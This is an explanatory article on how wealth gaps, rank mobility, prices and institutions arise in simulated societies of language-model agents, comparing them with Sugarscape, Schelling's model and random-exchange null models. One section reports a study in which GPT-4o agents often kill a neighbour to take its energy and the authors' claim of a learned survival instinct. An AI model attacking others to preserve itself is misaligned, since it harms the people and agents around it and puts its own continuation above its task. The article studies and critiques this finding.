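# Inequality, Class, Markets and Institutions in Societies of Language-Model Agents

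## What is a society of language-model agents, and how are class and inequality measured in one?

A society of language-model agents is a population of computer programs that interact repeatedly under common rules in a shared simulated world or on a public online platform. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, makes each program's decisions. Researchers give the programs money, homes and jobs, run the simulation, and then measure the wealth gaps, ranks, prices, customs and sometimes written laws that have formed. Populations range from a couple of dozen to ten thousand or more. Some researchers build these societies to learn about people. Others study them because AI agents have begun to interact outside the laboratory, and they consider the resulting social order important in itself.

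An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly reads a description of its situation, chooses an action and receives the result. The model is called the agent's backing model. An agent society is a population of LLM agents that interact repeatedly in a shared environment. The word "society" suggests more than repeated interaction, and researchers disagree about whether any existing system justifies it.

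### The loop inside one agent

On its own, a language model turns text into more text. It carries nothing over from one request to the next unless the surrounding software includes it again. That software is also most of what makes a model an agent. It describes what the agent can perceive, such as who is nearby, what is for sale and what time it is, and searches a store of past events for relevant ones. It sends this to the model with a sketch of the character and the available actions, and the model returns a choice. The software then carries out or refuses the choice, updates the world and records the outcome for use in the next round.

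Haase and Pokutta (2025), in *Beyond Static Responses*, match this cycle to military strategist John Boyd's "observe, orient, decide, act" loop and use it to sort systems into six levels. Level 0 is a bare text generator with no memory. Level 3 is a single agent that runs the whole loop, level 4 is a team of such agents, and level 5 is a large population whose interactions produce new norms.

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) presented a full working version of the loop. Each agent had a "memory stream", a growing list of plain sentences about what it had perceived. The list soon outgrew the amount of text the model could read at once, so the program scored every memory for recency, importance and relevance. Recency decayed by a factor of 0.995 for each game hour since the program last retrieved the memory, which leaves about 89% after a day. The language model rated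 importance from 1 to 10, giving a 2 to cleaning a room and an 8 to asking a crush out on a date. Relevance measured how close the memory's meaning was to the current situation. The program rescaled the three scores to a common range, added them with equal weight, and put the highest-scoring memories into the prompt.

Two further parts of the program kept the agents' behaviour coherent over a day. When the importance ratings of an agent's recent events added up to more than 150, the program prompted the model to list questions that the agent's latest 100 memories could answer, and stored the resulting conclusions as new memories. It also had the model plan ahead, first as a rough agenda, then by the hour, then in blocks of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, a character called Klaus ate lunch at noon, at half past twelve and again at one.

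Park and colleagues caution that verbs such as "plan" and "decide" are shorthand for what the program does and do not imply human-like agency. This caution applies to the whole field.

### What the designer supplies

Language-model agents need an environment to act in, and someone has to build it. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) is a good current example because it documents the parts of its simulated town. The environment is a map of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 762 places, 735 of which have priced menus. One hundred agents live there, and each can perceive only what is within 80 metres. Their endowments, meaning what they hold at the start, are a cash wallet and a bank balance, and some agents also own a business. They can take 19 actions, including buying food, starting a shift, setting a price, paying another agent and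 inviting one to talk.

The world advances in pulses of one simulated hour, so a two-week run has 336 pulses. Agents wake and act at staggered moments within a pulse, rather than all at once. A study's horizon is the length of simulated time it covers, which here ranges from two to 26 weeks.

In the 2023 simulated town of Park and colleagues, the prompt for each character started as one paragraph, which the program split into phrases and stored as the character's first memories. The pharmacist John Lin therefore started with memories of loving his family, liking one neighbour and knowing others only by name.

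Each of these parts affects what inequality can appear. In a world with no action for lending, no class of creditors can form, however capable the underlying model is. An agent that can see only 80 metres cannot respond to a cheaper menu across town. If the set-up makes some agents owners and the rest shift workers, that division exists before any agent acts, and a researcher who later finds it in the data is only observing the set-up.

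A wealth gap can also be an accounting error if the simulation creates or loses money by accident. In the Pokhara town, money enters only through a tourist account and leaves only through a government one, and Regmi and colleagues checked the total at every recorded pulse. If an agent grows richer, the ledger can be used to trace where the money came from.

### Checkerboards, sugar and a Valentine's party

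Long before language models, social scientists built artificial societies with agent-based models. These are simulations in which many simple actors follow coded rules and the researcher studies the overall pattern.

The most famous early agent-based model, in Schelling's *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), needed no computer. Schelling scattered 138 pieces of two kinds over a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, leaving the other squares empty. A piece counted as content if at least half of its neighbours were of its own kind. Schelling moved each discontented piece to the nearest vacant square where it would be content, then did the same for any pieces that had become discontented in the meantime, until none was left. The average share of neighbours of the same kind rose from 53% to about 83% for one kind and from 46% to about 80% for the other.

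The rule did not require this separation, since an alternating pattern would also have given every piece the half it required. Separation grew because each move changed the neighbourhoods of others and set off further moves. Schelling warned that one can usually not infer individual motives from the aggregate pattern, because a strongly divided board is compatible with quite mild preferences. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* that Schelling used no empirical data to set the preferences or the size of a neighbourhood. The model establishes that a mechanism can produce segregation, but not that it did so in Chicago.

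Sugarscape, which Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell built at the Brookings Institution in the 1990s, introduced wealth in the form of sugar, the only food on the landscape where its agents live. Each agent looks as far as it can, finds the richest site, goes there and eats (Tyson, 1997, *Artificial Societies*). Agents differ in how far they can see and how fast they burn sugar, and both traits stay fixed for life. An agent that runs out of sugar dies, and one that gathers more than it burns accumulates a stock. Across many runs and variations of the rules, a few agents ended up with much of the sugar. In a later public version, Modeling Commons' *Sugarscape 3 Wealth Distribution*, only a minority of agents hold more than the average, and most stay near the amount they started with.

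Epstein and Axtell built in part of that inequality, and part of it emerged. No line of code makes a few agents rich, but the code does include unequal eyesight, unequal metabolism and uneven land, and the foraging rule turns these into unequal wealth. Whether inequality is emergent or built in becomes a more pressing question when a language model replaces the foraging rule, as it does in several newer versions.

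Epstein (1999) called the artificial society a new scientific instrument and described the approach as "generative", meaning that it explains a norm or a price by showing how the interactions of individuals produce it. Sugarscape suits that purpose because its rule for behaviour fits in one sentence. Language-model agents can hold a conversation, but the model behind them is trained on an enormous body of human writing, and its behaviour can't be reduced to a rule that short.

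Park and colleagues ran the first town-sized society of language-model agents. Its 25 agents used an early-2023 version of ChatGPT, a model now several generations old, and simulating two game days cost thousands of dollars. At the start, only one agent, Isabella, knew that she planned to give a Valentine's Day party. By the end, 12 of the other 24 knew, and five of them came. Of the seven who stayed away, three said they had other commitments, and four expressed interest but had made no plan to go. The number of agents who knew that another character was running for mayor rose from one to eight.

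The town showed that information and some coordination could spread through a population of LLM agents without a script. Park and colleagues did not measure wealth, and two days would have been too short for anyone's fortunes to change. Measuring class and inequality requires money, a longer simulation and some calculation.

### The Gini coefficient

The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient. It is 0 when all agents hold the same amount, and it approaches 1 when one agent in a large population holds everything. To compute it, line up the agents from poorest to richest, call their holdings x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, and let S be the total. Then, in the form that *The Emergence of Inequality*, a tutorial chapter on Sugarscape, turns into code:

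G = 2(1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ) / (n·S) − (n + 1)/n

If five agents hold 1, 1, 2, 4 and 12 coins, the total is 20. Multiplying each holding by its rank from poorest to richest and adding the results gives 1 + 2 + 6 + 16 + 60 = 85. Twice that is 170, and dividing by 5 × 20 gives 1.7. Subtracting 6/5 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.5.

The Gini can also be calculated more intuitively, as the average gap between the holdings of two agents picked at random, divided by twice the average holding. The same agent can be picked twice. Here the average gap and the average holding are both 4 coins, so the Gini is 4/8, or 0.5 again.

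The Gini coefficient for n agents cannot exceed (n − 1)/n, so its maximum with five agents is 0.8. This makes small populations look slightly more equal than large ones with the same extremes. In the Pokhara town, which had 100 agents, the Gini was about 0.67 after two weeks, and the richest tenth held 58% of the wealth.

### Rank persistence and quintile mobility

The Gini doesn't depend on which agent holds the 12 coins. Suppose the five agents pass the five holdings around in a circle, one step a day. The Gini is 0.5 every day, but over five days each agent's daily holdings add up to 20 coins, so the Gini of those totals is 0. An observer who looked only at the daily figure would report a very unequal society and miss that no agent stays rich or poor.

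Stratification means a lasting ranking, so it takes a second measurement. Rank persistence is the correlation between agents' wealth ranks at the start of a run and their ranks at the end. Regmi and colleagues use Spearman's version. If d is the number of places an agent has moved, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of all d²) / (n(n² − 1))

A value of 1 means that every agent kept the same rank, 0 means that the first ranking does not predict the last, and −1 means that the order is fully reversed.

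If the holders of 4 and 12 coins trade places, the holdings are still 1, 1, 2, 4 and 12, so the Gini is still 0.5. Two agents have each moved one rank, so the squared rank changes add up to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. This calculation gives the two agents with one coin separate ranks. If they share the average of the two ranks, as is usual in statistical software, ρ is 0.895. The table adds two other changes from the same starting point.

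| What happens to the five agents | Gini afterwards | Rank correlation | Agents in a new fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The holders of 4 and 12 trade places | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2 of 5 |
| The holder of 12 trades places with the lowest-ranked agent | 0.5 | −0.6 | 2 of 5 |
| Everyone receives 4 more coins | 0.25 | 1 | none |

A Gini coefficient alone doesn't show whether the poor stay poor, because inequality can stay the same while agents change rank and can halve without any agent changing rank.

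The last column of the table shows quintile mobility, the share of agents who change group when the population is sorted by wealth into five equal groups at the start and again at the end. The quintile is the simplest stand-in for class in these simulations, but it is crude. Quintile mobility counts a move into the next group the same as a move from bottom to top, which is why the first two rows have the same mobility but very different correlations. In a larger population, it also misses all movement within a group, so it is best read together with the correlation.

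The natural baseline for judging how much agents move between wealth fifths is a null model, a version of the process with random or rule-following actors that shows which patterns need no language model. Suppose the final ranking of 100 agents is random and unrelated to the first. Each fifth has 20 places, so an agent that started in the poorest fifth has a 20% chance of ending there and an 80% chance of ending in another fifth. The same holds for every other fifth, so independent reshuffling moves 80% of agents to a different fifth on average.

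Full mobility is therefore 80%, since 100% would require every agent to leave its group. In the two-week runs of Regmi and colleagues, 21% of agents changed quintile, and rank persistence was 0.964. This is much less movement than random reshuffling would produce, but it could reflect either a rigid society or the short length of the runs.

### Institutions and emergence

A social order includes institutions as well as wealth. An institution is a shared rule, norm or convention, written or unwritten, that guides behaviour in a population. Rules, norms and conventions differ in what sustains them.

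A convention holds because each member gains by doing what the others do. Schelling gives the example of passing to the right of an oncoming car. Once most drivers do it, the rest will do it without police. Conventions can also be bad. Schelling mentions typewriter keyboards and screw pitches, which may outlast their usefulness because nobody gains by changing alone. A norm is different because a member may gain by breaking it. It holds because members expect others to comply and to disapprove of whoever doesn't. An enforced rule adds somebody with the power to judge a breach and attach a consequence to it.

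Simulations also have software limits, which are easy to confuse with all of these. The Pokhara platform caps the number of conversations an agent can hold at once and rejects any invitation beyond the cap. Agents ran into this cap thousands of times in a single run, but they had no way to exceed it, so their compliance is not evidence that they respect rules.

The 2023 town had the opposite problem. Its shops closed at around five, but the software still let agents in, and a few entered after hours. Some also entered a dormitory bathroom meant for one person while another agent was inside. Park and colleagues suggest labelling the room a "one-person bathroom", because the designers had not stated the norm anywhere an agent could read it. So when a study reports that agents obey a rule, it helps to know whether they were told about it and whether they could have broken it.

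A pattern is emergent if the agents' interaction produced it and nobody wrote it into the rules, endowments or prompts. Schelling's clusters are clearly emergent, because the rule has agents seek only half their neighbors from their own group, yet they end up with four-fifths. The Valentine's party is only partly emergent. The prompts contained Isabella's plan and one guest's crush on another, but not how the invitation would spread or who would come.

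This definition is harder to apply to language models than to Schelling's pieces, because a model has already learned from accounts of parties in its training text what people do with an invitation. If 25 agents then behave like guests, their behaviour could come from their interaction or from their training. The definition leaves out the training text, so the party's spread counts as emergent. But a pattern that each agent would produce from its training alone, without neighbours to interact with, is a poor example of something produced by a society.

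### Two things one might be studying

Researchers run these simulations for two purposes. The first is to model human society. Xue and colleagues describe computers as "artificial laboratories" for experiments that would be too expensive, illegal or immoral to run on real populations. The agents stand in for people, so a simulation is better the more closely they behave as people would.

The second purpose is to study the agents themselves. In *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) propose studying AI agents much as researchers study humans and animals, by observing them, intervening and testing hypotheses about what they do in context. This approach does not require believing that the agents resemble people.

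A result that shows a simulation is a poor model of people can still be a finding about its agents. Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 Nepalese rupees each to 20 agents picked at random, and the recipients spent about 3 to 4% of the money. In the studies of human households they cite, the share was 20 to 50%. The simulated town is therefore a badly flawed model of Nepalese shopkeepers, but the result still shows what agents running on this backing model do with a windfall in this environment, which matters to anyone planning to give such agents budgets. Applying a result to people takes a further argument that a study of the agents themselves doesn't need.

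The most demanding statement of the second purpose comes from Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, a position paper that treats agent societies as an object of science distinct from both large collections of agents and simulations of humans, and sets four conditions for a valid one:

- **Individualized objectives.** Each agent pursues its own interests or those of its user, even against other agents or the system. The aims need not differ: traders who all maximize their own profit qualify. A planner, a coder and a reviewer who jointly write one program do not.
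- **Rules and governance.** A shared structure fixes what agents may do, what they can see, who settles conflicts and what follows from a violation. Agents that meet on the open internet with no common protocol lack this.
- **Autonomy.** The agents make the decisions. Trading algorithms that execute a fixed strategy form, at most, a society of the firms that own them.
- **Scale and complexity.** Many agents interact over a sustained period, and collective patterns result that nobody could read off the individuals. Three agents haggling over a price are too few. Chatbots that serve billions of users fail as well, since they have no lasting influence on one another.

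Lee and colleagues argue that no valid agent society exists yet by this standard. The agents in the 2023 town were autonomous, but they were too few and shared cooperative goals. AgentSociety, a 2025 simulation, had enough agents (10,000), but they still had cooperative goals and rules fixed by the designer. Market experiments give agents rival profit motives, but often include only two agents. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has enough agents, but its public posts don't show how much of the activity was prompted by human owners.

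The verdict on the 2023 town is a little harsh, but the evidence mostly supports it. Park and colleagues themselves found their agents overly cooperative, and Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion even when it had nothing to do with her interests. One painter did skip the party to work on an upcoming show, which looks like an individual objective. A bigger problem is that the conditions have no thresholds. Lee and colleagues treat both three agents and 25 as too few, but don't say how many would be enough. They list making the properties measurable as future work, and they don't claim that the list is complete.

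In the Pokhara town, which their review does not cover, agents have private balances and some employ others, so it comes closer to giving them individual objectives than the town of 2023 did. But it has 100 inhabitants, and Regmi and colleagues list "no governance" among its limitations. No authority in the town can tax the rich or protect them, so its Gini coefficient, whatever the value, measures inequality of wealth without government intervention.

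## Do wealth gaps arise among the agents, or are they built in?

The Gini coefficient of about 0.67 in the Pokhara town is within the range of real countries. Greenberg and Gao (2023), in *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling*, list wealth Ginis for ten large economies around 2000, from 0.55 in China to 0.80 in the United States, with Germany at 0.667. Programs that move money around by coin toss reach figures just as high, so a high Gini doesn't show that agents are saving, trading and competing somewhat as people do. Any claim that language models produced a wealth gap has to begin with a comparison to these programs, which are the null models for wealth.

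### Random exchange

Suppose every agent starts with the same amount of money. In each round, two agents chosen at random toss a coin, and the loser gives the winner one dollar. If the loser has nothing, no money moves, so nobody goes into debt. This repeats many thousands of times, and no agent has a strategy or an advantage.

Drăgulescu and Yakovenko (2000) ran simulations of this kind in *Statistical mechanics of money*. At first, the agents' holdings spread evenly above and below the starting amount. Then some agents reached zero and could lose no more, so many agents ended up near zero, while there was no upper limit on what an agent could hold.

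A case with three agents and three dollars shows why so many agents end up with little. Every trade is as likely as its reverse, so in the long run all ten ways of dividing the dollars are equally common. Only one of the ten gives each agent a dollar. A given agent has nothing in four of the ten, one dollar in three, two dollars in two and all three dollars in one. With many agents and many dollars, this declining pattern becomes an exponential curve. If T is the average holding, the share of agents who hold more than m is e^(−m/T), so only about 37% hold more than the average.

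In an exponential distribution, the richer of two agents holds T more than the poorer on average, however much the poorer one holds. Dividing this average gap by twice the average holding, which is also T, gives a Gini of T/2T, or 0.5. Real incomes have a similar Gini. *Evidence for the exponential distribution of income in the USA* compares the exponential distribution with American tax data for 1979 to 1997, in which the Gini rose from 0.47 to 0.56.

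The figure of 0.5 assumes that each payment is small compared with what agents usually hold. For larger payments, wealth is distributed in discrete steps. *Two more ways of spelling Gini Coefficient with Applications* (2022) derives the Gini of this distribution as 1/(2 − p), where p is the share of agents with nothing. If the average agent holds enough for 100 payments, the Gini is 0.502. If it holds enough for only one, half the agents have nothing and the Gini is 0.667, the same as Germany's wealth Gini.

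Drăgulescu and Yakovenko tried three rules for the size of the payment, then added firms that borrow capital, hire workers and sell a product, and the distribution of money stayed exponential. Allowing debt increased inequality, even though the agents were as mindless as before. When agents with an average of 1,000 units could owe up to 800, the typical gap between two agents grew from 1,000 to 1,800, which by the same calculation raises the Gini from 0.5 to 0.9.

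The overall distribution of wealth is unequal and does not change, but each agent's wealth keeps rising and falling. Over a long enough run, every agent is rich at some times and poor at others, so no lasting classes form.

### The yard-sale model

The ranking becomes permanent if the stake is a fraction of the poorer agent's wealth. In this version, called the yard-sale model, two agents still toss a fair coin, but one agent eventually ends up with everything. Börgers and Greengard (2023) give a short proof of this in *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model*.

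Suppose the stake is 20% of the poorer agent's wealth, and an agent with 100 dollars always meets richer partners. If it wins once and then loses once, it goes up to 120 dollars and down to 96. The reverse order also leaves it with 96. After ten wins and ten losses it has about 66 dollars. Each bet is fair, so the agent's expected wealth stays at 100 dollars, but a few long winning streaks account for much of that average. The typical agent loses wealth, and its stakes shrink too, so it recovers slowly.

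The fairness of the bets also explains why one agent ends up with all the money. Each agent's wealth follows a fair game within fixed bounds, so it must eventually settle. But as long as two agents have money, they will keep meeting and changing each other's holdings, so wealth can settle only when one agent owns everything. Because expected wealth never changes, an agent that starts with 1% of the money has exactly a 1% chance of becoming that owner. Börgers and Greengard note that always staking less does not change this chance.

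When one of 100 agents holds all the wealth, the Gini is 0.99. A run that starts from equality and stops early can end almost anywhere below that, so a study's result depends partly on how long it runs. Even a tiny wealth tax prevents total concentration if the program shares the revenue equally, because every agent then receives something each round. Capping the stakes also reduces inequality, according to *Limiting risk to reduce inequality* (2025), provided the odds already somewhat favour the poorer party.

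The two null models differ in whether luck adds to wealth or multiplies it. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (Wagner, 2025) connects this difference to real economies, where people at the bottom mostly accumulate wages, which add to wealth, and people at the top mostly accumulate returns on assets, which multiply it. Greenberg and Gao report that a version of the yard-sale model with redistribution, an advantage for the rich and some debt fits the American wealth distribution remarkably well. So even a close match to a real country's whole distribution, let alone its Gini, is not evidence about the minds of the agents that produced it.

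In small societies, the Gini coefficient may be too uncertain to compare with anything. *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (2026) covers a live economy with 22 seats for agents. The economy's Gini was about 0.58 on a measure moderated by taxes and refunds, and about 0.75 on a raw count of the items each agent had created. The 95% interval around the first figure runs from 0.41 to 0.72, which includes the 0.5 that random exchange produces and the Ginis of most countries on Greenberg and Gao's list.

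### Where inequality can come from

In a simulation, inequality has at least five possible sources, and each calls for a different comparison.

| Source | What it looks like | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting endowments | Some agents begin with a shop or more cash | Rerun with equal starts |
| Production rules | Some agents harvest more, or assets earn unequal returns | Change the rule and keep the agents |
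| Gates to better jobs | A post requires a credential or a house | Remove the gate |
| Chance | Lucky meetings, illness, random prizes | Repeat the run and see whether the same agents get rich |
| The agents' decisions | Saving, studying, sharing, cheating | Put coded or random actors into the same world |

Production rules alone can move the Gini across most of the range seen in real countries. In the model in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), agents earn persistently different returns on their wealth. Increasing the spread of those returns from 0.03 to 0.05 to 0.07 raised the final Gini from about 0.44 to 0.63 to 0.75, and the share of the richest 1% rose from 12% to 39%. In the random-exchange model, *Wealth exchange under ceiling and flooring constraints* (2026) finds that raising the minimum wealth lowers the Gini, while raising the maximum increases it.

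The sources of inequality also affect one another. In *Toward Simulating Networked Societies with Formal Institutions Using AI Agents*, Richards, Cowser and colleagues (2026) simulated a society of 20 members who could keep their tokens, give them away or use them to steal. The members were not language models but coded agents, with strategies that approximate human play. Some societies started equal and others started with a Gini of 0.59, modelled on Great Britain. Agents drawn from the same pool of strategies kept more and attacked more when the society started unequal, and the economy grew less. One optimized government reduced the unequal society's Gini to about 0.20. Starting endowments therefore affect what agents do as well as what they have, so a researcher who sees a lot of theft can't attribute all of it to the agents' character.

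*Origin of Inequality in Transegalitarian Societies* (Sobkowicz, 2026) makes a similar separation in a rule-based model of hunter-gatherers with a surplus. The model includes skill, luck, greed, inheritance, teaching and the tendency of similar people to pair up. The resulting hierarchy was more meritocratic when the society valued skill and contribution, and more oligarchic when it valued accumulated wealth.

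The cleanest way to measure what interaction adds to inequality is to have the same agents choose alone first. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) does this with 48 songs and 13 populations, each running on a different language model. The Gini here measures inequality in the songs' popularity, not in wealth. It averaged 0.446 when agents chose independently, 0.706 under weak social influence and 0.794 under strong influence. More than half of the 0.794 was already present when agents didn't know what the others liked, so without the independent baseline, the effect of herding could be overstated.

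### AIvilization v0

The clearest example of a built-in ladder is AIvilization v0, a public online society that opened in late August 2025. *AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a population of tens of thousands of LLM agents. Human users create the agents and steer them by setting a long-term goal or sending a direct command, such as to buy ten fish. Time in the society runs seven times faster than in the real world.

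Work and production use up an agent's energy and satiety, so it has to sleep and buy food. Agents fall ill at random, and a safety net supplies basic food to those in lasting trouble. Studying raises an agent's education score at a fixed rate per hour, but it costs money and takes time that the agent could have spent earning.

Jobs come in six tiers. To apply for one, an agent needs a high enough education score and good enough housing, and the higher tiers also require it to use up certain goods. Better housing brings more applications per hiring round and access to more advanced production. The education requirement for a given job is

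required score = the larger of (a fixed floor) and (the 1 − π quantile of all agents' current scores)

where π is the share of the population that the designers want to be eligible. Fan and colleagues give the example of π = 0.28. The quantile is then the score that 72% of agents do not exceed.

If 100 agents have 100 different scores, the bar is the 72nd score from the bottom, and 29 agents meet the education requirement because a score equal to the bar passes. If everyone then studies until their scores are 200 points higher, the bar also rises by 200 points and the same 29 agents qualify. About 28% of agents therefore meet the requirement however hard the population works, and an agent below the bar can qualify only by overtaking another.

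The floor is the main exception. If it is 900 points and only ten agents have reached it, only those ten qualify, and more can qualify by studying until the share reaches about 28%. Ties are another exception, since all agents with exactly the threshold score pass together. The housing requirement can only reduce the number who qualify.

The required score also affects pay. Wages in the lower three tiers track only the general price level, while wages in the upper three also include a premium that can rise, but never fall, as the required score rises. So if the whole population studies harder, the share that qualifies stays the same, and pay at the top can rise relative to pay at the bottom. Studying makes any agent more efficient in production, but it helps an agent get a top job only if that agent studies more than others.

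The results are as expected given these rules. Median wealth at the end of the observation period rose with education score, though not in a straight line. Chief executives, school principals and hospital directors were the richest, doctors and teachers were in the middle, and service and manual workers were the poorest. Fan and colleagues themselves call the stratification "an outcome of the simulation's core rules", but they regard the process by which agents sort themselves into the strata as emergent.

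That distinction is fair, but their evidence is a snapshot, so it can't show whether agents at the top rose from below or how long they stayed there. It also can't show whether study makes agents richer or richer agents simply study more, since study costs money.

Agents that rose to high-status jobs had often been told early on by their users to study, and to put off work, until their score passed some threshold. Fan and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation and that a controlled experiment would be needed to show whether the instruction caused the success. Users who give good advice about school probably give good advice about other things, which could also explain the result. If the instruction did cause the success, the user's foresight deserves at least as much credit as the language model's.

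A separate experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the agents' decisions. Groups of 80 agents started with no money, no goods and no education, and differed only in their planning software. When told to produce valuable goods, earn money and stay healthy, agents with the full planner reached an average net worth of 110,098, compared with 75,237 for those that could pursue only one line of reasoning at a time. On a task that combined earning with study, agents with a simplified planner did better than those with the full one, 259,514 to 239,980. So the planning software affects how rich agents become even when the world stays the same, and in the first task the full planner made agents almost 50% richer. These are group averages, so they don't show whether wealth within any group was more or less equal.

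### Prices in AIvilization

AIvilization's agents trade with an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of each good and a pool of money. It sets prices by keeping the product of the two quantities constant. If the pools hold 1,000 fish and 304,000 coins, a fish costs 304 coins. An agent that buys ten must pay about 3,071 coins to keep the product constant, or 307 per fish, and the price then rises to about 310. The program creates new money when agents sell and destroys money when they buy. One agent's gain therefore need not be another's loss, and neither coin-toss model applies directly. The right null model would be agents that follow coded rules in the same world.

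Fan and colleagues used 400,000 transactions to check whether the simulated market shows two patterns found in real financial markets. The first is heavy tails, meaning extreme price changes are more common than a bell curve predicts. Excess kurtosis, which measures this, is 0 for a bell curve and often 5 to 10 for daily returns on stock indices. It ranged from 6.6 to 9.9 for ten goods in the simulation. All ten goods also showed the second pattern, volatility clustering, to some degree, with big price changes tending to follow other big changes.

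Neither measure captures the size of the price changes, which was tiny. Over a week of real time, or about seven simulated weeks, the price of fish stayed between 304.398 and 304.808, a range of about 0.13%, and its largest fall from a peak was 0.07%. A deep pool could explain this stability. In the example above, buying ten fish raises the price by 2%, but with a pool a thousand times larger the same purchase raises it by 0.002%. Other prices moved more, and the price of transistors rose while that of the silicon ore they are made from held steady. Still, because a formula sets every price in this market, price changes with the same shape as real ones are weak evidence that the traders behave like people.

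### Old models with new decision-makers

One can learn what a language model adds to a simulation by replacing only the rule that makes the agents' decisions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *SOCIOVERSE2* for ten classical simulations, including Schelling's segregation model and Sugarscape. They ran each simulation once with its coded rule and again with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, three models from 2024 and early 2025. The coded and language-model agents received the same observations and chose from the same actions.

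The Sugarscape version had 200 agents and lasted 100 steps. Each agent burned 1 to 4 units of sugar per step and could see 1 to 6 squares, so the agents still had the differences in metabolism and vision that drove inequality in the original. Zhang and colleagues compared the survivors' number, mean wealth and Gini coefficient with the averages from ten coded runs. A consistency score summarizes such comparisons as 1 minus the typical relative error, so a run that misses every outcome by 10% scores 0.90.

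Across the ten simulations, individual runs of the coded rule scored 0.911 against their own average, because chance makes every run a little different. The language models scored 0.898, 0.900 and 0.885. On average, replacing the rule with a language model changed the group outcomes barely more than rerunning the rule with new random numbers.

This is good evidence that much of the pattern comes from the worlds rather than the agents. It is less exact about inequality, because a Sugarscape run could match mean wealth and survivor numbers perfectly, miss the Gini by 17%, and still score 0.90. If the coded Gini were 0.50, that would allow anything from 0.41 to 0.59. The match was also poor in places. The gap was widest in a prisoner's dilemma tournament, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or betray, because the coded strategies there are deterministic and every deviation counts.

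In Schelling's model, changing the prompt affected how quickly agents settled more than how segregated they became. Agents given only the numbers that Schelling's rule uses were all content by step 12, about as soon as the coded agents. When the prompt also mentioned moving costs, patience and confidence in staying put, agents moved less readily and took until step 18, but they ended up just as segregated.

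A larger version used census data for Chicago, with 19,235 agents representing about 2.65 million residents. Zhang and colleagues displaced 15% of households at random and let the agents move for 15 steps. The index of separation between Black and White residents, which runs from 0 to 1, recovered from 0.716 to 0.782, against a true value of 0.835. The number of language-model households moving at each step fell from about 1,050 to 250 as the old pattern returned, whereas coded households kept moving at the maximum rate. The language model may explain this decline in moves, but its version also included a filter that limited moves into areas with too many of the household's own group, which is not listed among the limits the coded versions shared.

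### Sharing and killing on a sugar landscape

In the basic version of Sugarscape, agents only forage, so a language model in their place has little chance to be greedy or kind. Epstein and Axtell also coded rules for combat, trade and lending, and some newer versions leave such choices to a language model. In *You Only Align Once* (2026), 100 language-model agents trade sugar and spice, and either side can break a deal after agreeing to it.

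Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Moving cost 2 units of energy, staying put cost 1, and a food source supplied 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could give energy to others, kill a neighbour and take its energy, or spend 150 units to produce offspring. The prompt listed these actions but set no goal, not even survival.

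In runs of 1,000 steps with at most 60 agents, GPT-4o agents shared often and sometimes attacked, while GPT-4.1-mini agents reproduced often and shared little. In the clearest comparison, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, two Gemini 2.5 models attacked in 50%, and the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. The rules and endowments were identical, so here the choice of model decided whether one agent took everything.

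One sentence in the prompt could matter as much. When Masumori and Ikegami added "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%. The reported averages and spreads are consistent with six trials per condition, which would mean that GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about 8% of the time.

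Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as evidence of genuine survival instincts that the models absorbed from human writing. This is hard to accept without larger samples, because the behavior is sensitive to framing and because their own table shows that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. That result also weakens the claim that larger models are more aggressive. In another test, agents had to cross lethal poison to reach a treasure they had been told to collect. GPT-4o's compliance fell from 100% to 33.3%, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still crossed every time. All of these models are now at least a generation old, so the rates are of historical interest and the variation between models is more useful.

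The study does not report a wealth distribution, and one would be hard to interpret. When one of two equally wealthy agents kills the other, the pair's Gini rises from 0 to 0.5, the maximum for two agents, if the dead agent is counted with zero wealth, but it stays at 0 if only the survivor is counted. SocioVerse2 measures only survivors in its Sugarscape runs, as many such simulations do, so a society that lets its poorest agents die can look more equal than one that keeps them alive.

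## Can an agent rise or fall between classes?

Agents in the Pokhara town change rank, but so slowly that most of the movement takes longer than two weeks to appear. Regmi and colleagues started 98 runs and kept 91. They dropped six because a third language model kept breaking down within four simulated hours, and one because only 56 tourists arrived, fewer than the minimum of 56.5 they had set in advance. Most runs lasted two simulated weeks, but four lasted 12 weeks and one lasted 26. The table covers the runs with ordinary tourist numbers, in which the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B made the decisions.

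| Length of run | Runs | Rank persistence | Agents in a new fifth | Gini at the end | Share held by richest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9 | 0.964 | 21% | 0.672 | 58% |
| 12 weeks | 4 | 0.832 | 45% | 0.654 | 54% |
| 26 weeks | 1 | 0.752 | 46% | 0.643 | 51% |

The rank-persistence correlation can be converted into the number of places agents typically moved in the ranking. Among 100 agents, a correlation of 0.964 corresponds to a typical move of about 8 places (the square root of the average squared move). The typical move is about 17 places after 12 weeks and 20 after 26, compared with about 41 if the ranks were reshuffled at random.

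After two weeks, nearly all the agents are close to where they started, and a researcher who stopped then could reasonably conclude that the society has little mobility. By week 12, almost half are in a different fifth from the one they started in. Regmi and colleagues point out that most studies of agent societies run for two weeks or less. That is too short to judge mobility.

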